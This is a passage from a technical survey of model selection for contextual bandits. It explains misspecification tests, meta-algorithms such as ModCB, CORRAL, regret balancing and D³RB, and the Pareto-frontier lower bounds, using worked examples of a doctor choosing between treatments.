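The test can detect a deviation only if it samples an affected action. Suppose there are 20 features and one action in 1,000 departs from the linear pattern. The test samples 21 actions, so if it chooses them at random, it has about a 2% chance of including the one that departs. If that action is the best, OFUL may never choose it.

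Ghosh and colleagues prove that OFUL shares this problem with every algorithm that has regret of order d√T on all linear problems. Any such algorithm has regret proportional to T on some problem where just one action deviates from the linear model. To keep its regret of order d√T on a linear problem with about √T inferior actions, the algorithm must try at least one of them only a few times. If that action's reward were raised to make it the best, the algorithm would probably not detect the change.

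The paper therefore assumes that deviations are widespread, so that a linear prediction from d actions to another is wrong by at least l, except with a small probability β. Even then, when the class is wrong, the regret bound is of order √(NT) + (β + δ₂)·T, where δ₂ is the probability that noise hides the deviation. More samples reduce δ₂ but not β. The paper reports regret of order √(NT) for this case by treating both probabilities as negligible.

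Their experiment with data from a Yahoo! search-ranking competition shows how much sampling the test can need to choose correctly. They grouped the data into 500 actions with 50 features and an average reward of 1.13. A linear model was off by 0.15 on average and by 0.67 at most. With 70 samples per action, the test correctly chose UCB, but only after 3,570 rounds of sampling, during which regret was high. With 10 samples per action, it took 510 rounds but wrongly chose OFUL, and regret stayed high afterwards.

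*No-Regret Linear Bandits under Gap-Adjusted Misspecification* (2025) describes the method as suited to a "favourable case" in which the learner can test for linearity. That seems right to me. The method makes sense if the features are either good or bad for nearly all actions, but it can easily miss a few important exceptions.

### Testing prediction error

A learner with several nested classes can instead compare how well they predict. Ghosh, Sankararaman and Ramchandran (2021), in *Model Selection for Generic Contextual Bandits*, do this with Adaptive Contextual Bandit (ACB), which also works in epochs of doubling length. Before epoch m, it splits the previous epoch's data in half. It fits a model from every class to the first half and computes each model's mean squared error S_j on the second half. It then picks the smallest class j with

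S_j ≤ S_M + √(m/2^m),

where M is the largest class, and runs FALCON, the version of FALCON+ for finite classes, with that class until the epoch ends.

The method requires the largest class to contain the truth, since that class's error is the standard for judging the others. It also requires the classes to be separated, meaning that for every action, any model from a class that is too small has a mean squared error of at least Δ relative to the true average rewards. If both assumptions hold, regret is the same, up to logarithms, as if the learner had known the right class from the start, plus a term of order log T/Δ² for selecting the class and a term that grows with the logarithm of the largest class's size.

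That cost doesn't grow much with T but can be large. If a class that is too small has a typical error of 0.1, Δ is 0.01. The margin √(m/2^m) doesn't fall below 0.01 until epoch 18, after about 130,000 rounds. A simpler version, which explores at random for 2√T rounds and then tests once, has a selection cost of order log T/Δ⁴.

ACB can reject a class because of prediction errors that never affect a decision, whereas Safe-FALCON reacts only to lost reward. But ACB can move to a better class and keep learning, while Safe-FALCON has only one class and stops learning.

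Prediction error can also be low when the class is about to fail. Suppose the learner in the two-action example can choose between straight lines and a larger class that includes step functions. Once it acts well, its data on action 1 are skewed as before, so a test on those data would favour the straight lines and the learner would repeat its old mistakes. This is consistent with the theorem, whose separation assumption fails here because a straight line predicts action 2 perfectly in every context.

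### What the tests miss

A test based on rewards can't reveal a better policy that the learner has never tried. In the problem used to prove the lower bound, all policies that ignore the context earn the same reward. Safe-FALCON's total reward therefore never drops, and its test almost certainly never fails, although it loses ε√(K − 1) in every round. So although failing the test is good evidence that the class is wrong, passing it is only weak evidence that the class is right.

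In *Proportional Response*, Krishnamurthy, Athey and colleagues (2023) study how much reward a learner gives up when it explores more. Their regression-based method doesn't assume realizability. A parameter ω, between 1 and K, sets how much weight the method puts on the quality of the policy it recommends at the end. In the best case, which requires a correct class and a clear best action in every context, ω = 4 can halve the regret of the final policy but doubles regret during the experiment. They prove that any algorithm with such an improvement must have a similar increase in regret during the experiment on these problems.

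Small errors can also go undetected for a long time. With two actions, the learning allowance in Safe-FALCON's test of a single epoch is about 29√ξ per round. Suppose ξ is 10/n, as it might be for a linear model with ten features, where n is the number of rounds in the previous epoch. A drop of 0.1 in average reward then exceeds the allowance only when n is more than 800,000. The theorem allows for this delay, but the test would never detect such a drop for a doctor with a few thousand patients.

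A permanent switch also relies on the environment staying the same. If a new strain of the disease makes drug A ineffective after the switch, a doctor whose safe policy favours drug A will keep prescribing it, because Safe-FALCON runs no more tests. If the strain arrives before the switch, the drop in recoveries may trigger the test even though the class is correct, and the learner will then choose its safe policy using outdated results.

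A more recent test makes the response reversible. Afshar and Pacchiano (2025), in *Improved Training Mechanism for Reinforcement Learning via Online Model Selection*, apply it to a set of reinforcement learning agents that take turns acting. The method, called D³RB, comes from earlier work by Dann and colleagues. It keeps an estimate d̂ for each agent, which implies that the agent's average regret after n turns is at most d̂/√n. It flags an agent when

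average reward + noise margin + d̂/√n ≤ the highest value of (average reward − noise margin) among all agents.

As in Safe-FALCON, the right-hand side is a reward level that some policy has almost certainly reached. A flagged agent has done worse than its estimate d̂ allows, so the method doubles d̂. The next turn always goes to the agent with the smallest d̂√n, so a flagged agent gets fewer turns but can still be chosen later. An agent with twice the regret coefficient of another gets roughly a quarter as many turns.

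Afshar and Pacchiano tested the method on four Atari games with three neural networks of different designs. The best network got between 41% and 58% of the turns, and the combined learner performed about as well as that network alone. They also compared six selection methods on simulated robot-control tasks, using five agents that updated their policies at different speeds. D³RB and a close variant did best. UCB led early but stalled because it had committed to an agent that was best only at the beginning. An older method that permanently removes flagged agents did much worse. That method also evaluates agents by theoretical regret bounds, so permanent removal may not be the main reason.

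The results are averages over only three runs. The changes in performance came from the agents' own learning, so the experiments don't show how the method would handle a change in the environment. Because the test compares the agents only with one another, it can't detect a flaw they all share.

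## Choosing among several hypothesis classes during learning

When it is unclear which hypothesis class to use, a learner can run one base learner per class and use a meta-algorithm to choose which of them acts in each round. This is straightforward under full information, because every base learner can learn from every round. Under bandit feedback, a base learner usually learns only from the rounds in which it acts, so the meta-algorithm's choices also determine how good each base learner becomes.

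### Why a good base learner can look bad

Suppose the doctor with two drugs runs two base learners. The age-blind learner considers only "always A" and "always B", while the age-aware learner also considers policies that depend on age. The age-blind learner soon settles on drug A and cures 60% of its patients. The age-aware learner will eventually cure 80%, but while choosing at random it cures only 55%. If the doctor compares them after twenty patients each and keeps the one with the better record, she may well discard the age-aware learner permanently.

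Giving the neglected learner an occasional turn is of limited help, because a learner with few turns has high average regret. Suppose a base learner's regret after n turns is 2√n, which is 2/√n per turn. If it acts in all of 10,000 rounds, it loses an average of 0.02 per turn. If it acts in only 1% of them, it has 100 turns and loses an average of 0.2 per turn. In general, a learner chosen with probability p has an average regret per turn about 1/√p times what it would be if the learner had acted throughout. It can therefore be hard to tell from rewards alone whether a learner has a bad class or too little data.

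Base learners can sometimes share data. LinUCB, for instance, can learn from actions that another learner chose. In reinforcement learning, Afshar and Pacchiano note that one agent can reuse another's experience by weighting each sequence of actions by how much more likely its own policy was to produce it than the other agent's. The weight multiplies at each step, so ten steps that were each twice as likely give a weight of 1,024, and the estimates become very noisy.

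### ModCB: testing whether a larger class explains more

ModCB, the method that Foster, Krishnamurthy and Luo introduced for linear models, runs only one base learner at a time. It has a sequence of nested classes with more and more features, and it starts with the smallest. With K actions, round t goes as follows:

1. With probability (K/t)^(1/3), the learner takes a random action and stores the result for testing.
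2. Otherwise it follows a version of EXP4 that searches the policies of the current class.
3. For each larger class, it estimates how much the best model in that class differs from the best model in the current one.
4. If an estimate exceeds a threshold, it moves to the smallest class for which this happens and restarts EXP4 there.

ModCB uses EXP4 rather than LinUCB because LinUCB can fail on a wrong class, and the current class may be wrong until the learner reaches the right one. The learner also takes some actions at random, which keeps the test data evenly spread so that its good choices cannot skew them. With two actions, it acts at random in about 13% of rounds by round 1,000 and about 1% by round one million.

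The quantity in step 3 is the average of (f(x, a) − g(x, a))² over contexts and random actions, where f and g are the best-fitting models in the two classes. Fitting both models to estimate it requires too much exploration for the smaller class. With d features in the larger class, the error after n random rounds is about d/n, so the learner would need many random rounds to make it small.

ModCB only needs to estimate the gap, a single number equal to the squared length of an average vector. Each random round gives a noisy observation of that vector. ModCB multiplies pairs of different observations, whose noise is independent and cancels on average. Squaring the average of the observations would also multiply each observation's noise by itself, and those products do not cancel. Leaving out those products reduces the error to about √d/n, which for 1,000 features and 500 random rounds is about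 0.06 instead of 2, ignoring constants.

If some class contains the truth, regret is of order T^(2/3)·d^(1/3), where d is the number of features in the smallest such class. Random exploration adds regret of order T^(2/3), and so does the time spent in a class that is too small before the test can detect the gap. Exploring less would reduce the first source of regret but increase the second. For a million rounds and ten relevant features, the bound is about 21,500, compared with 3,200 for a learner that knew the right class. A learner that used all of 1,000 available features would have a bound of about 31,600. The saving is modest here, but it grows with the number of irrelevant features.

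Foster, Krishnamurthy and Luo simulated a problem with 1,000 features, of which ten mattered. ModCB consistently did better than LinUCB with all the features. On average it also did better than a learner given only the ten that mattered, because ModCB sometimes stayed with fewer than ten and found a nearly optimal policy sooner. So a slightly wrong class can be the better choice when the number of rounds is limited.

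The theorem requires features that vary enough to be distinguished, and its bound worsens quickly as they become redundant. It also requires one of the classes to be correct. If none is, two classes can have the same best-fitting model even though the larger one contains a better policy, and ModCB then has no basis for moving to the larger class. EXP4 still competes with the best policy in the class where ModCB stops, but that class is not guaranteed to be a good one.

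Krishnamurthy and Athey (2021), in *Optimal Model Selection in Contextual Bandits with Many Classes via Offline Oracles*, choose a class with an offline procedure of the kind used for ordinary regression. The procedure takes the learner's data and returns a model from a suitable class, which the learner then uses to choose actions. If one class is right, regret is optimal for that class up to a logarithm in the number of classes, provided there are enough rounds or an extra assumption makes wrong classes easier to detect. The guarantee does not cover the case in which every class is wrong.

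### CORRAL: compensating neglected learners

CORRAL, which Agarwal, Luo, Neyshabur and Schapire introduced in *Corralling a Band of Bandit Algorithms* (2016), keeps all M base learners running and gives each a probability of acting. As in EXP4, it divides the observed loss by the probability of the choice that produced it, but here the choice is of a base learner. If ℓ is a learner's estimated loss, η its learning rate and p its probability, the new probability p′ satisfies

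1/p′ = 1/p + η·(ℓ − λ),

where CORRAL picks the number λ that makes the probabilities sum to one.

After a loss, this rule reduces the probability of a rarely chosen learner less than exponential weights do. Suppose one of two learners has a 0.05 probability of being chosen, is chosen, and incurs a loss of 1, so its estimated loss is 1/0.05 = 20. With η = 0.1, CORRAL lowers its probability to about 0.045, while exponential weights with the same learning rate would lower it to 0.007.

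CORRAL also raises a learner's learning rate η slightly each time that learner's probability falls to a new low, by about 11% when T is 10,000. Most algorithms of this type lower their learning rates over time. Raising the rate lets a low-probability learner regain probability quickly once it starts to do well, which makes up for its slow start.

In the proof, let ρ be the highest value that 1/p reaches for the best base learner. If that learner's regret is d√T when it runs alone, choosing it rarely can raise this to about d√(Tρ). The higher learning rate subtracts a term proportional to ρ/η from the meta-algorithm's own regret. Since ρ grows faster than √ρ, this term eventually exceeds the base learner's regret, and the regret left after the subtraction is never more than about η·d²·T. Setting η to about 1/(d√T) keeps total regret at order d√T, ignoring M and logarithms.

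This choice of η requires knowing d. If d is unknown and η is 1/√T, the bound becomes d²√T. For d = 10 and a million rounds, the bound is 100,000 instead of 10,000.

The original CORRAL also passes the rescaled feedback on to the base learners. A learner that acts once in a hundred rounds then receives rewards a hundred times their actual size, so someone has to adapt each base learner and prove that it can handle them. Pacchiano, Rao and colleagues (2020), in *Model Selection in Contextual Stochastic Bandit Problems*, remove this requirement for stochastic problems. In their version, a chosen base learner acts for two rounds:

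1. It follows its current policy and learns from the unscaled reward.
2. It picks one of its past policies at random and follows that, and the meta-algorithm receives only this second reward.

Replaying past policies is useful because a regret bound limits a learner's total loss but not its loss at any given moment. A learner might be using a bad policy just when the meta-algorithm stops choosing that learner. The average loss of its past policies is at most its regret bound divided by its number of turns, which shrinks steadily. The drawback is that the learner has to store every policy it has used.

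Pacchiano, Rao and colleagues also analyse a simpler meta-algorithm, EXP3.P, which guarantees every base learner a minimum probability of being chosen. Its regret is of order d·T^(2/3) when d is unknown. This is lower than CORRAL's d²√T if d exceeds T^(1/6), which is 10 for a million rounds.

Foster, Gentile and colleagues generalise CORRAL's compensation in Hedged-FTRL. FTRL, or follow the regularized leader, picks the probabilities that minimise the total estimated loss so far plus a penalty on extreme probabilities. Viewed as a form of FTRL, CORRAL reduces a learner's accumulated loss whenever it raises that learner's rate. Hedged-FTRL makes this reduction an explicit part of the design, which allows penalties other than CORRAL's.

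In a variant from *No-Regret Online Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Losses and Transitions* (2023), the main part of the credit grows with √ρ. If there are four base learners and the probability of one falls from 1/4 to 1/100, √ρ rises from 2 to 10, and the credit grows in proportion to that increase of 8. A bad learner gains little from this, because its further losses soon use up the credit.

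If every class is wrong, CORRAL's guarantee depends on its base learners. Each copy of EXP4 still has a regret bound against the best policy in its class, so CORRAL also has one against the best policy in each class, though with a larger regret term. LinUCB's usual regret bound fails when its class is wrong, so it can't be used to derive a useful bound for CORRAL.

### Balancing claimed regret

In regret balancing, each base learner comes with a proposed upper bound R(n) on its regret after n turns, which may be false. The algorithm in *Regret Bound Balancing and Elimination for Model Selection in Bandits and RL* (Pacchiano, Dann and colleagues, 2020) always chooses the learner whose bound on its regret so far is lowest, and eliminates a learner when its rewards contradict its bound.

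Suppose the age-blind learner claims a regret of at most √n. The age-aware learner has more to learn and claims 2√n, or n if that is smaller, since no learner can lose more than 1 per round. If ties go to the age-blind learner, the first eight rounds are as follows:

| Round | Age-blind claim so far | Age-aware claim so far | Who acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | Age-blind |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | Age-aware |
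| 3 | 1 | 1 | Age-blind |
| 4 | 1.41 | 1 | Age-aware |
| 5 | 1.41 | 2 | Age-blind |
| 6 | 1.73 | 2 | Age-blind |
| 7 | 2 | 2 | Age-blind |
| 8 | 2.24 | 2 | Age-aware |

In the long run, the two learners' claims stay equal when the age-blind learner gets four turns for every turn the age-aware learner gets. If both claims were true, total regret would be at most about twice the smaller claim. With M learners, it would be at most about M times the smallest claim.

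The age-blind learner's claim is false, because it loses 0.2 per patient relative to the best policy, which exceeds √n after 25 turns. To detect this, the meta-algorithm uses the same test as D³RB, with the claimed regret in place of D³RB's estimate. If learner i's claim is true, the best policy's average reward is at most i's own plus i's claimed regret per turn, apart from noise. The meta-algorithm therefore eliminates learner i when, for some other learner j,

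U_i/n_i + R_i(n_i)/n_i + w(n_i) < U_j/n_j − w(n_j),

where U is a learner's total reward, n its number of turns, and w(n) = c·√(ln(M·ln n/δ)/n) the margin at error probability δ. With c = 1, δ = 0.05 and plausible rewards for the two learners, the test looks like this:

| | After 1,000 patients | After 4,000 patients |
|---|---|---|
| Age-blind: turns | 800 | 3,200 |
| Average reward + claim per turn + margin | 0.60 + 0.035 + 0.084 = 0.72 | 0.60 + 0.018 + 0.042 = 0.66 |
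| Age-aware: turns | 200 | 800 |
| Average reward − margin | 0.72 − 0.164 = 0.56 | 0.755 − 0.084 = 0.67 |
| Result | Both stay | Age-blind learner is out |

By then, using the age-blind learner has led to about 640 fewer recoveries. The test is slow mainly because the age-aware learner has had so few turns that its average is still uncertain. The same effect appears in the general bound. If the best learner with a true claim has a claimed regret bound of d√n, total regret is of order (M + d√B)·d√T, where B is the number of learners with false claims. As with CORRAL, the bound has an extra factor of d, part of which no meta-algorithm can avoid.

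When every learner with a false claim loses a fixed amount per turn, as the age-blind learner does, the test eventually eliminates them all. The extra loss then hardly grows with T, and the bound approaches M·d√T.

Unlike ModCB, balancing does not require the features to vary sufficiently, and it allows infinitely many actions. But its test assumes that all the learners face similar contexts. If an adversary picks the contexts, one learner may look better only because it had easier patients. For nested linear classes, Pacchiano, Dann and colleagues therefore choose learners at random and have every learner compute, in each round, a lower bound on the reward of the action it would have taken. They then test all the bounds together over the same rounds. If the test fails, at least one bound is false, and because the classes are nested, the smallest class must be misspecified.

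The analysis assumes that at least one learner's claim is true. If all the claims are false, the test still leaves at least one learner, because a learner cannot contradict itself. But the remaining learners may all perform poorly, and the bound no longer applies. A user can prevent this by including a learner whose claim is certain to hold.

### One copy per guess at ε

Regret balancing also works with the earlier idea of running one copy of a learner per guess at ε. Each copy can be a modified LinUCB, which has regret of order d√T + ε√d·T if its guess is correct. Pacchiano, Dann and colleagues start with a guess of 1/√d and halve it for each further copy. Copy i, with guess ε_i, claims

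R_i(n) = C·(d√n + ε_i·√d·n), or n if that is smaller,

where C covers constants and logarithms. For the largest guess, this claim is at least n, so it always holds. The guesses can stop once the term in ε_i adds no more than the learning term over the whole run.

For ten features and a million rounds, this takes eight copies, with guesses from 0.316 down to 0.0025. If the true ε is 0.03, the claim of the fourth copy, with a guess of 0.04, should hold. The copies with smaller guesses explore less, and the test removes them if they do badly. If they do well despite their wrong guesses, keeping them does no harm.

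Total regret is then of order M·(d√T + ε√d·T), ignoring logarithms and a term that does not grow with T. This bound has no extra factor of d because all the copies share the same learning term. The number of copies grows only with the logarithm of T, so not knowing ε increases regret only slightly.

Foster, Gentile and colleagues use Hedged-FTRL for the same purpose, but their base learners must work with rescaled rewards. Balancing works with ordinary base learners and extends to reinforcement learning. Stochastic CORRAL can also run one copy of the base learner per guess at ε, and its learning rate then depends only on d and T. If the right number of features, d, is also unknown, Pacchiano, Rao and colleagues run a copy for every combination of guesses, so eight guesses at ε and ten at d require 80 copies.

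This guarantee deals more directly than the earlier ones with the case in which no class is correct. The loss grows in proportion to ε, and the learner never has to find a correct class. But as with Safe-FALCON, a large ε means a large loss in every round.

### D³RB: estimating regret from realized rewards

Theoretical regret bounds are often far too high, so balancing that relies on them is slow to eliminate learners. *Data-Driven Online Model Selection With Regret Guarantees* (Pacchiano, Dann and Gentile, 2023) introduced D³RB to avoid using these bounds. As described earlier, D³RB starts every learner with the same small estimate d̂ and doubles a learner's estimate when its rewards fall too far behind those of the others.

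In the doctor's example, both learners start with d̂ = 1 and at first treat equal numbers of patients. With the same margins as before, the age-blind learner fails the test by the time each has treated 1,500 patients, after a loss of about 300 recoveries instead of 640. Its d̂ doubles to 2, and it doesn't get another turn until the age-aware learner has treated 6,000 patients, because 2·√1,500 = √6,000. Each further failure doubles d̂ again, so the age-blind learner's turns become rare but never stop entirely.

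With M learners, regret is of order d·M√T + d²·√(MT), where d is now the smallest regret coefficient that any learner actually had. A learner's coefficient is its highest regret so far divided by the square root of its number of turns. The variant ED²RB calculates d̂ directly from the gap in average rewards instead of doubling d̂, so the estimate can also fall.

Pacchiano, Dann and Gentile compared several meta-algorithms on six simulated problems. The table gives total regret, averaged over 100 runs, for four of them. "Balancing grid" is the older method with several copies of each learner, one for each possible claim.

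| What the base learners differ in | D³RB | ED²RB | CORRAL | Balancing grid | UCB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing but chance (five actions) | 431 | 560 | 5,498 | 6,452 | 574 |
| Amount of exploration (five actions) | 1,608 | 1,413 | 2,807 | 3,452 | 918 |
| Number of features (linear) | 1,733 | 1,556 | 3,166 | 4,223 | 3,932 |
| Number of features (linear, with contexts) | 2,347 | 2,365 | 5,294 | 6,258 | 5,718 |

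The last two tasks are the closest to choosing a hypothesis class, because five of fifteen features mattered and the base learners used different numbers of features. D³RB had about half the regret of CORRAL on both. UCB, which treats each base learner as an ordinary action, did best on one of the simple tasks but poorly on these two.

In the first task, choosing among the base learners helped greatly even though they were identical. A learner that explores too little may find the best action by luck or get stuck on a bad one, and the meta-algorithm can favour a copy that found the best action. Afshar and Pacchiano calculate how many copies are needed for at least one to succeed. If each fails independently with probability 0.3, four copies give a better than 99% chance of this.

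Their Atari experiments, in which D³RB performed about as well as the best of three networks, also show how much training the hedge can use up. All three agents learned to predict the future reward of each action. Compared with the best network, one alternative had about as many parameters but only one convolutional layer, the kind that processes images, and the other had as many layers but fewer parameters. D³RB divided the training episodes as follows:

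| Game | Single convolutional layer | Best network | Fewer parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 29% | 43% | 28% |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 40% | 41% | 19% |
| Asterix | 29% | 46% | 25% |
| Pong | 21% | 58% | 21% |

The network with fewer parameters failed in almost every game when trained alone, but still received between 19% and 28% of the episodes. The rule that a learner's share falls with the square of its regret coefficient allows this, because Afshar and Pacchiano proved the rule only up to constant factors. In their robot-control comparison, the agents' step sizes ranged from 0.01 to 0.000001, and D³RB outperformed methods including CORRAL.

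*ORSO* (2024) also uses D³RB, to select among candidate reward functions while an agent trains. *Bayesian Online Model Selection* (2026) takes a Bayesian approach to the same general problem. With six UCB learners that explored to different degrees, its meta-algorithm chose the best action almost as often as the best learner did. It also came close to the best of five Thompson sampling learners on a linear problem with 1,000 actions. Both tests were simulations, and the first ran for only 1,000 rounds.

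D³RB does not require any claimed regret bound to be correct, but its own guarantee becomes uninformative when every class is wrong. If even the best learner loses 0.1 in every round, its regret coefficient d grows to 0.1·√T after T rounds, and the d² term in the bound grows as 0.01·T^(3/2). After about 10,000 rounds, ignoring constants, the bound exceeds the total reward available. D³RB may still favour the learner that earns the most, but to get a useful proven bound in this case, the user has to return to claimed regret bounds that include a term for ε.

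## The unavoidable cost of not knowing the right class

The regret bounds for CORRAL, regret balancing and D³RB are all higher than the regret a learner could achieve if it knew the right class, and the excess grows with the size of that class. At the 2020 Conference on Learning Theory (COLT), Foster and colleagues asked whether a better algorithm could avoid this excess, but no algorithm can do so for general classes of policies.

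### The COLT 2020 open problem

Suppose a learner has nested classes of policies Π₁ ⊂ Π₂ ⊂ … ⊂ Π_M. If it knew that Π_m was the right one, it could run EXP4 on that class, with regret of order √(KT·ln|Π_m|). The open problem asks for a single algorithm that does nearly as well without this knowledge, so that

regret to Π_m ≤ constant × √(KT·(ln|Π_m| + ln m)) for every m at once.

Foster and colleagues also asked for a weaker guarantee, of order T^α·(ln|Π_m|)^(1−α) for some fixed α of at least 1/2 and less than 1. Because these exponents sum to one, average regret would still shrink to zero for any class the learner could have learned if given that class alone. A bound of √T·ln|Π_m| lacks this property. With a million rounds and ln|Π_m| = 1,000, a learner that knows the class loses about 32,000, ignoring constants and the number of actions. But √T·ln|Π_m| is a million, the most any learner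 could lose.

Under full information, the answer to the original question is yes. The learner can run one copy of exponential weights for each class. Every copy learns in every round, so comparing them adds little to the regret, at most about 107 with ten classes and 10,000 rounds.

Under bandit feedback, a natural attempt is to run EXP4 on all the policies but give those in small classes a head start. Foster and colleagues consider initial weights proportional to 1/(|Π_m|·m²). EXP4's regret to a policy with initial weight w is at most ln(1/w)/η + ηKT/2, so the best learning rate η is ten times higher for a class with ln|Π| = 100 than for one with ln|Π| = 1. The learner has to choose η without knowing which class it needs. If it sets η = C/√(KT) for some constant C, its regret to Π_m is about

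(ln|Π_m|/C + C/2)·√(KT),

ignoring a small term in ln m. A larger C helps with large classes and hurts with small ones.

### The Marinov–Zimmert frontier

This trade-off turns out to be essentially the best possible, as Marinov and Zimmert (2021), in *The Pareto Frontier of model selection for general Contextual Bandits*, proved. A Pareto frontier is the set of guarantees that no algorithm can improve for one class without making them worse for another. Here, ignoring logarithms and the numbers of actions and classes, it consists of the guarantees

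regret to Π_m of order max(C, ln|Π_m|/C)·√T,

with one constant C for all classes. Marinov and Zimmert achieve them with Hedged-FTRL, using a copy of EXP4 for each class.

A small class with ln|Π| = 1 contains about three policies. A large class with ln|Π| = 100 is slightly bigger, on this log scale, than the class of all policies that choose between two drugs using seven yes-or-no facts about the patient.

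| | Regret to the small class | Regret to the large class |
|---|---|---|
| Right class known | √T | 10√T |
| C = 1 | √T | 100√T |
| C = 3 | 3√T | 33√T |
| C = 10 | 10√T | 10√T |

With C = 1, the learner does as well on the small class as if it had known to use that class, but ten times worse than necessary on the large one. Over a million rounds, that is a loss of 0.1 per round instead of 0.01. With C = 10, the learner gains nothing from having a small class. It could have run EXP4 on the large class alone, which also gives 10√T for both because the large class contains the small one.

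Choosing C therefore amounts to betting on a class size. The learner matches the ideal rate only for classes with ln|Π| close to C².

### Why the learner cannot explore cheaply

The lower bound is easiest to understand through a problem in which the best action changes up to S times. The small class contains policies that rarely switch actions, and the large class contains those that switch up to S times. The logarithm of the large class's size is about S, ignoring logarithmic factors.

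Suppose the doctor has a standard drug and several new ones. Against the current strain of a disease, one new drug is slightly better than the standard drug and the others are worse. In Marinov and Zimmert's construction, the best drug has an average loss of 1/2 − Δ, the standard drug 1/2 − 7Δ/8 and the rest 1/2. Finding the best drug takes about K/Δ² trials, which add about K/Δ to the total loss compared with using the standard drug. But when the doctor has done nearly enough trials to find it, a new strain arrives and a different drug, chosen at random, becomes the best.

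If the doctor keeps experimenting through all S strains, she loses about SK/Δ compared with always giving the standard drug. Suppose she has promised to lose at most C√(KT) on that comparison. An adversary can choose Δ slightly below S√K/(C√T), so that experimenting with every strain would break the promise. At some point she has to stop experimenting, and no new strain arrives after that. She then misses out on an improvement of Δ/8 for nearly every remaining patient, which adds up to order Δ·T, or

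(S/C)·√(KT).

With four drugs, 100 strains, a million patients and C = 1, this is 200,000, ignoring constants. A doctor who knew S in advance could keep her regret to about 20,000. Telling her whenever a new strain arrives doesn't help, because she still doesn't know which drug works against it.

This argument applies to every algorithm, but it requires an environment that reacts to the learner. A disease is unlikely to mutate just because a doctor has finished testing some drugs. When the timing of changes doesn't depend on the learner's actions, algorithms can adapt to an unknown number of changes with regret of order √(SKT) + T^(3/4).

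### Fixed environments and proper algorithms

Marinov and Zimmert therefore give another construction, in which contexts and losses come from a fixed distribution. Action 3 always has a loss of 1/2 − Δ/4. Actions 1 and 2 have opposite losses, so trying either reveals both losses, while action 3 reveals nothing about them. The small class contains only the policy "always action 3". The large class adds k policies that use the context to choose between actions 1 and 2. At most one of these k policies has an average loss of (1 − Δ)/2, and the others average 1/2.

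Detecting whether a good policy exists is about as hard as finding it, so the learner can't quickly check for one before deciding whether to search. Suppose k is e^100 and Δ is 0.1. After 500 tries of actions 1 and 2, the good policy should be about 2.2 standard deviations better than average. Roughly one in eighty of the useless policies will look at least that good by chance, which is far too many to check. Marinov and Zimmert prove that no test based on these 500 observations can reliably detect a good policy.

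In general, detecting the good policy takes about ln k/Δ² tries, each of which loses order Δ compared with action 3. A learner guaranteed to lose at most C√T on that comparison can't make enough tries when Δ is below about ln k/(C√T). It then misses the good policy, and its regret to the large class is of order (ln k/C)·√T.

This proof of the full frontier covers only proper algorithms, which choose a policy in each round without looking at the context, as EXP4 does. An improper algorithm could use the context to pick the most informative rounds for experimenting. For improper algorithms in fixed environments, Marinov and Zimmert prove only that none can satisfy even the weaker guarantee, with T^α·(ln|Π_m|)^(1−α), in every problem. This answers the open problem, but an improper algorithm might still beat the frontier for classes of moderate size.

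The construction also covers the version of the open problem in which one of the classes contains the true reward model. So the learner does worse because it doesn't know which class is right, even when one of them is.

### The cost of favouring a fallback

A fallback can be seen as a class with a single member, so the logarithm of its size is zero. Guaranteeing very low regret to it still raises the worst-case regret to some other action, even without contexts. *The Pareto Regret Frontier for Bandits* (Lattimore, 2015) shows that if a learner's worst-case regret to one of K actions is at most B, its worst-case regret to some other action is at least of order KT/B. Lattimore's motivating example is a company that tries new strategies but wants especially low regret if its existing strategy turns out to be nearly the best.

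Suppose the doctor has a standard treatment, nine new ones and 10,000 patients. If she favors none of the ten treatments, her regret to each is about 300, ignoring constants. If she wants her regret to the standard treatment to be at most 100, her regret to one of the new ones can reach about 900.

The reason is that a limit of 100 allows about 1,110 trials of new treatments, or 123 of each, if every new treatment is worse than the standard one by 0.09. She needs about 1/0.09² trials of a treatment, also 123, to notice that it is better by 0.09. If the difference is slightly smaller, she can overlook a better treatment and lose almost 0.09 for each of her 10,000 patients. A limit of about 9 would leave her with no useful guarantee for the new treatments. The constants in Lattimore's proof are loose, so these figures illustrate the trade-off between the regrets but are not exact minimums.

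Under full information, this protection adds much less regret to the other actions. Lattimore cites a regret bound of order √(T·ln(1/ρ)) for an action with initial weight ρ. If the doctor could see how every patient would have fared on every treatment, she could give the standard treatment a weight of 0.9999 and split the rest among the new ones. Her regret would be about 1 to the standard treatment and 338 to each new one, compared with 152 to every treatment under equal weights. Under bandit feedback, keeping worst-case regret constant for one action forces regret proportional to T for all the others.

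### The limit for linear models

The same trade-off applies to linear models with an unknown number of relevant features. With a fixed, finite set of actions, a learner that knows the first d features are the relevant ones can achieve regret of order √(dT), ignoring logarithmic factors. Zhu and Nowak (2021) prove in *Pareto Optimal Model Selection in Linear Bandits* that no algorithm can achieve this rate for every d at once. Under mild conditions on the sizes involved, an algorithm with regret at most B on problems with few relevant features has regret at least dT/(1,024·B) on some problem with up to d relevant features.

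A learner that keeps its regret near √T when only a few features matter must therefore have regret of order d√T on larger problems, which is √d times the √(dT) rate. Because of the factor of 1,024, this result is much more informative about growth rates than about regret on a particular problem. CORRAL achieves d√T in this setting, which Zhu and Nowak show puts it on the frontier. They also introduce LinUCB++, which reaches the frontier by a different method and did better than CORRAL in their experiments.

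*Causal Bandits* (2024) shows a similar frontier for a learner that doesn't know whether its actions affect the reward only through a variable it can observe. Ignoring logarithms, the product of the regret when this condition holds and the regret when it fails must be about KT, where K is the number of actions and T the number of rounds. With 100 actions, a variable with four values and a million rounds, the ideal regrets are 2,000 if the condition holds and 10,000 if it fails. A learner that achieves 2,000 when the condition holds must have a regret of about 50,000 when it fails.

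### Selecting between two good learners

Having to choose among base learners can add regret even when one of them is perfect. Pacchiano and colleagues construct a problem with two base learners, one of which always takes the best action. The other takes a worse action less and less often, so its average loss per round shrinks in proportion to 1/(√t·ln t). This difference shrinks so fast that even infinitely many rounds would not provide conclusive evidence of which learner is better. In each round, the meta-algorithm has at least a one-in-four chance of picking the worse learner, and its regret is of order √T/ln T.

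A meta-algorithm therefore can't generally preserve the very low regret of order ln T that algorithms such as UCB achieve when one action is clearly best. *Regret Balancing for Bandit and RL Model Selection* (2020) explains that a learner can estimate its regret from rewards only to within order √T. With rewards of 0 or 1, the total over a million rounds can easily vary by 500 through chance, which hides the difference between a regret of 14 and one of 200. However, the extra regret proven to be unavoidable is much smaller than this noise, only about 7 after a million rounds using the constants in the proof by Pacchiano and colleagues.

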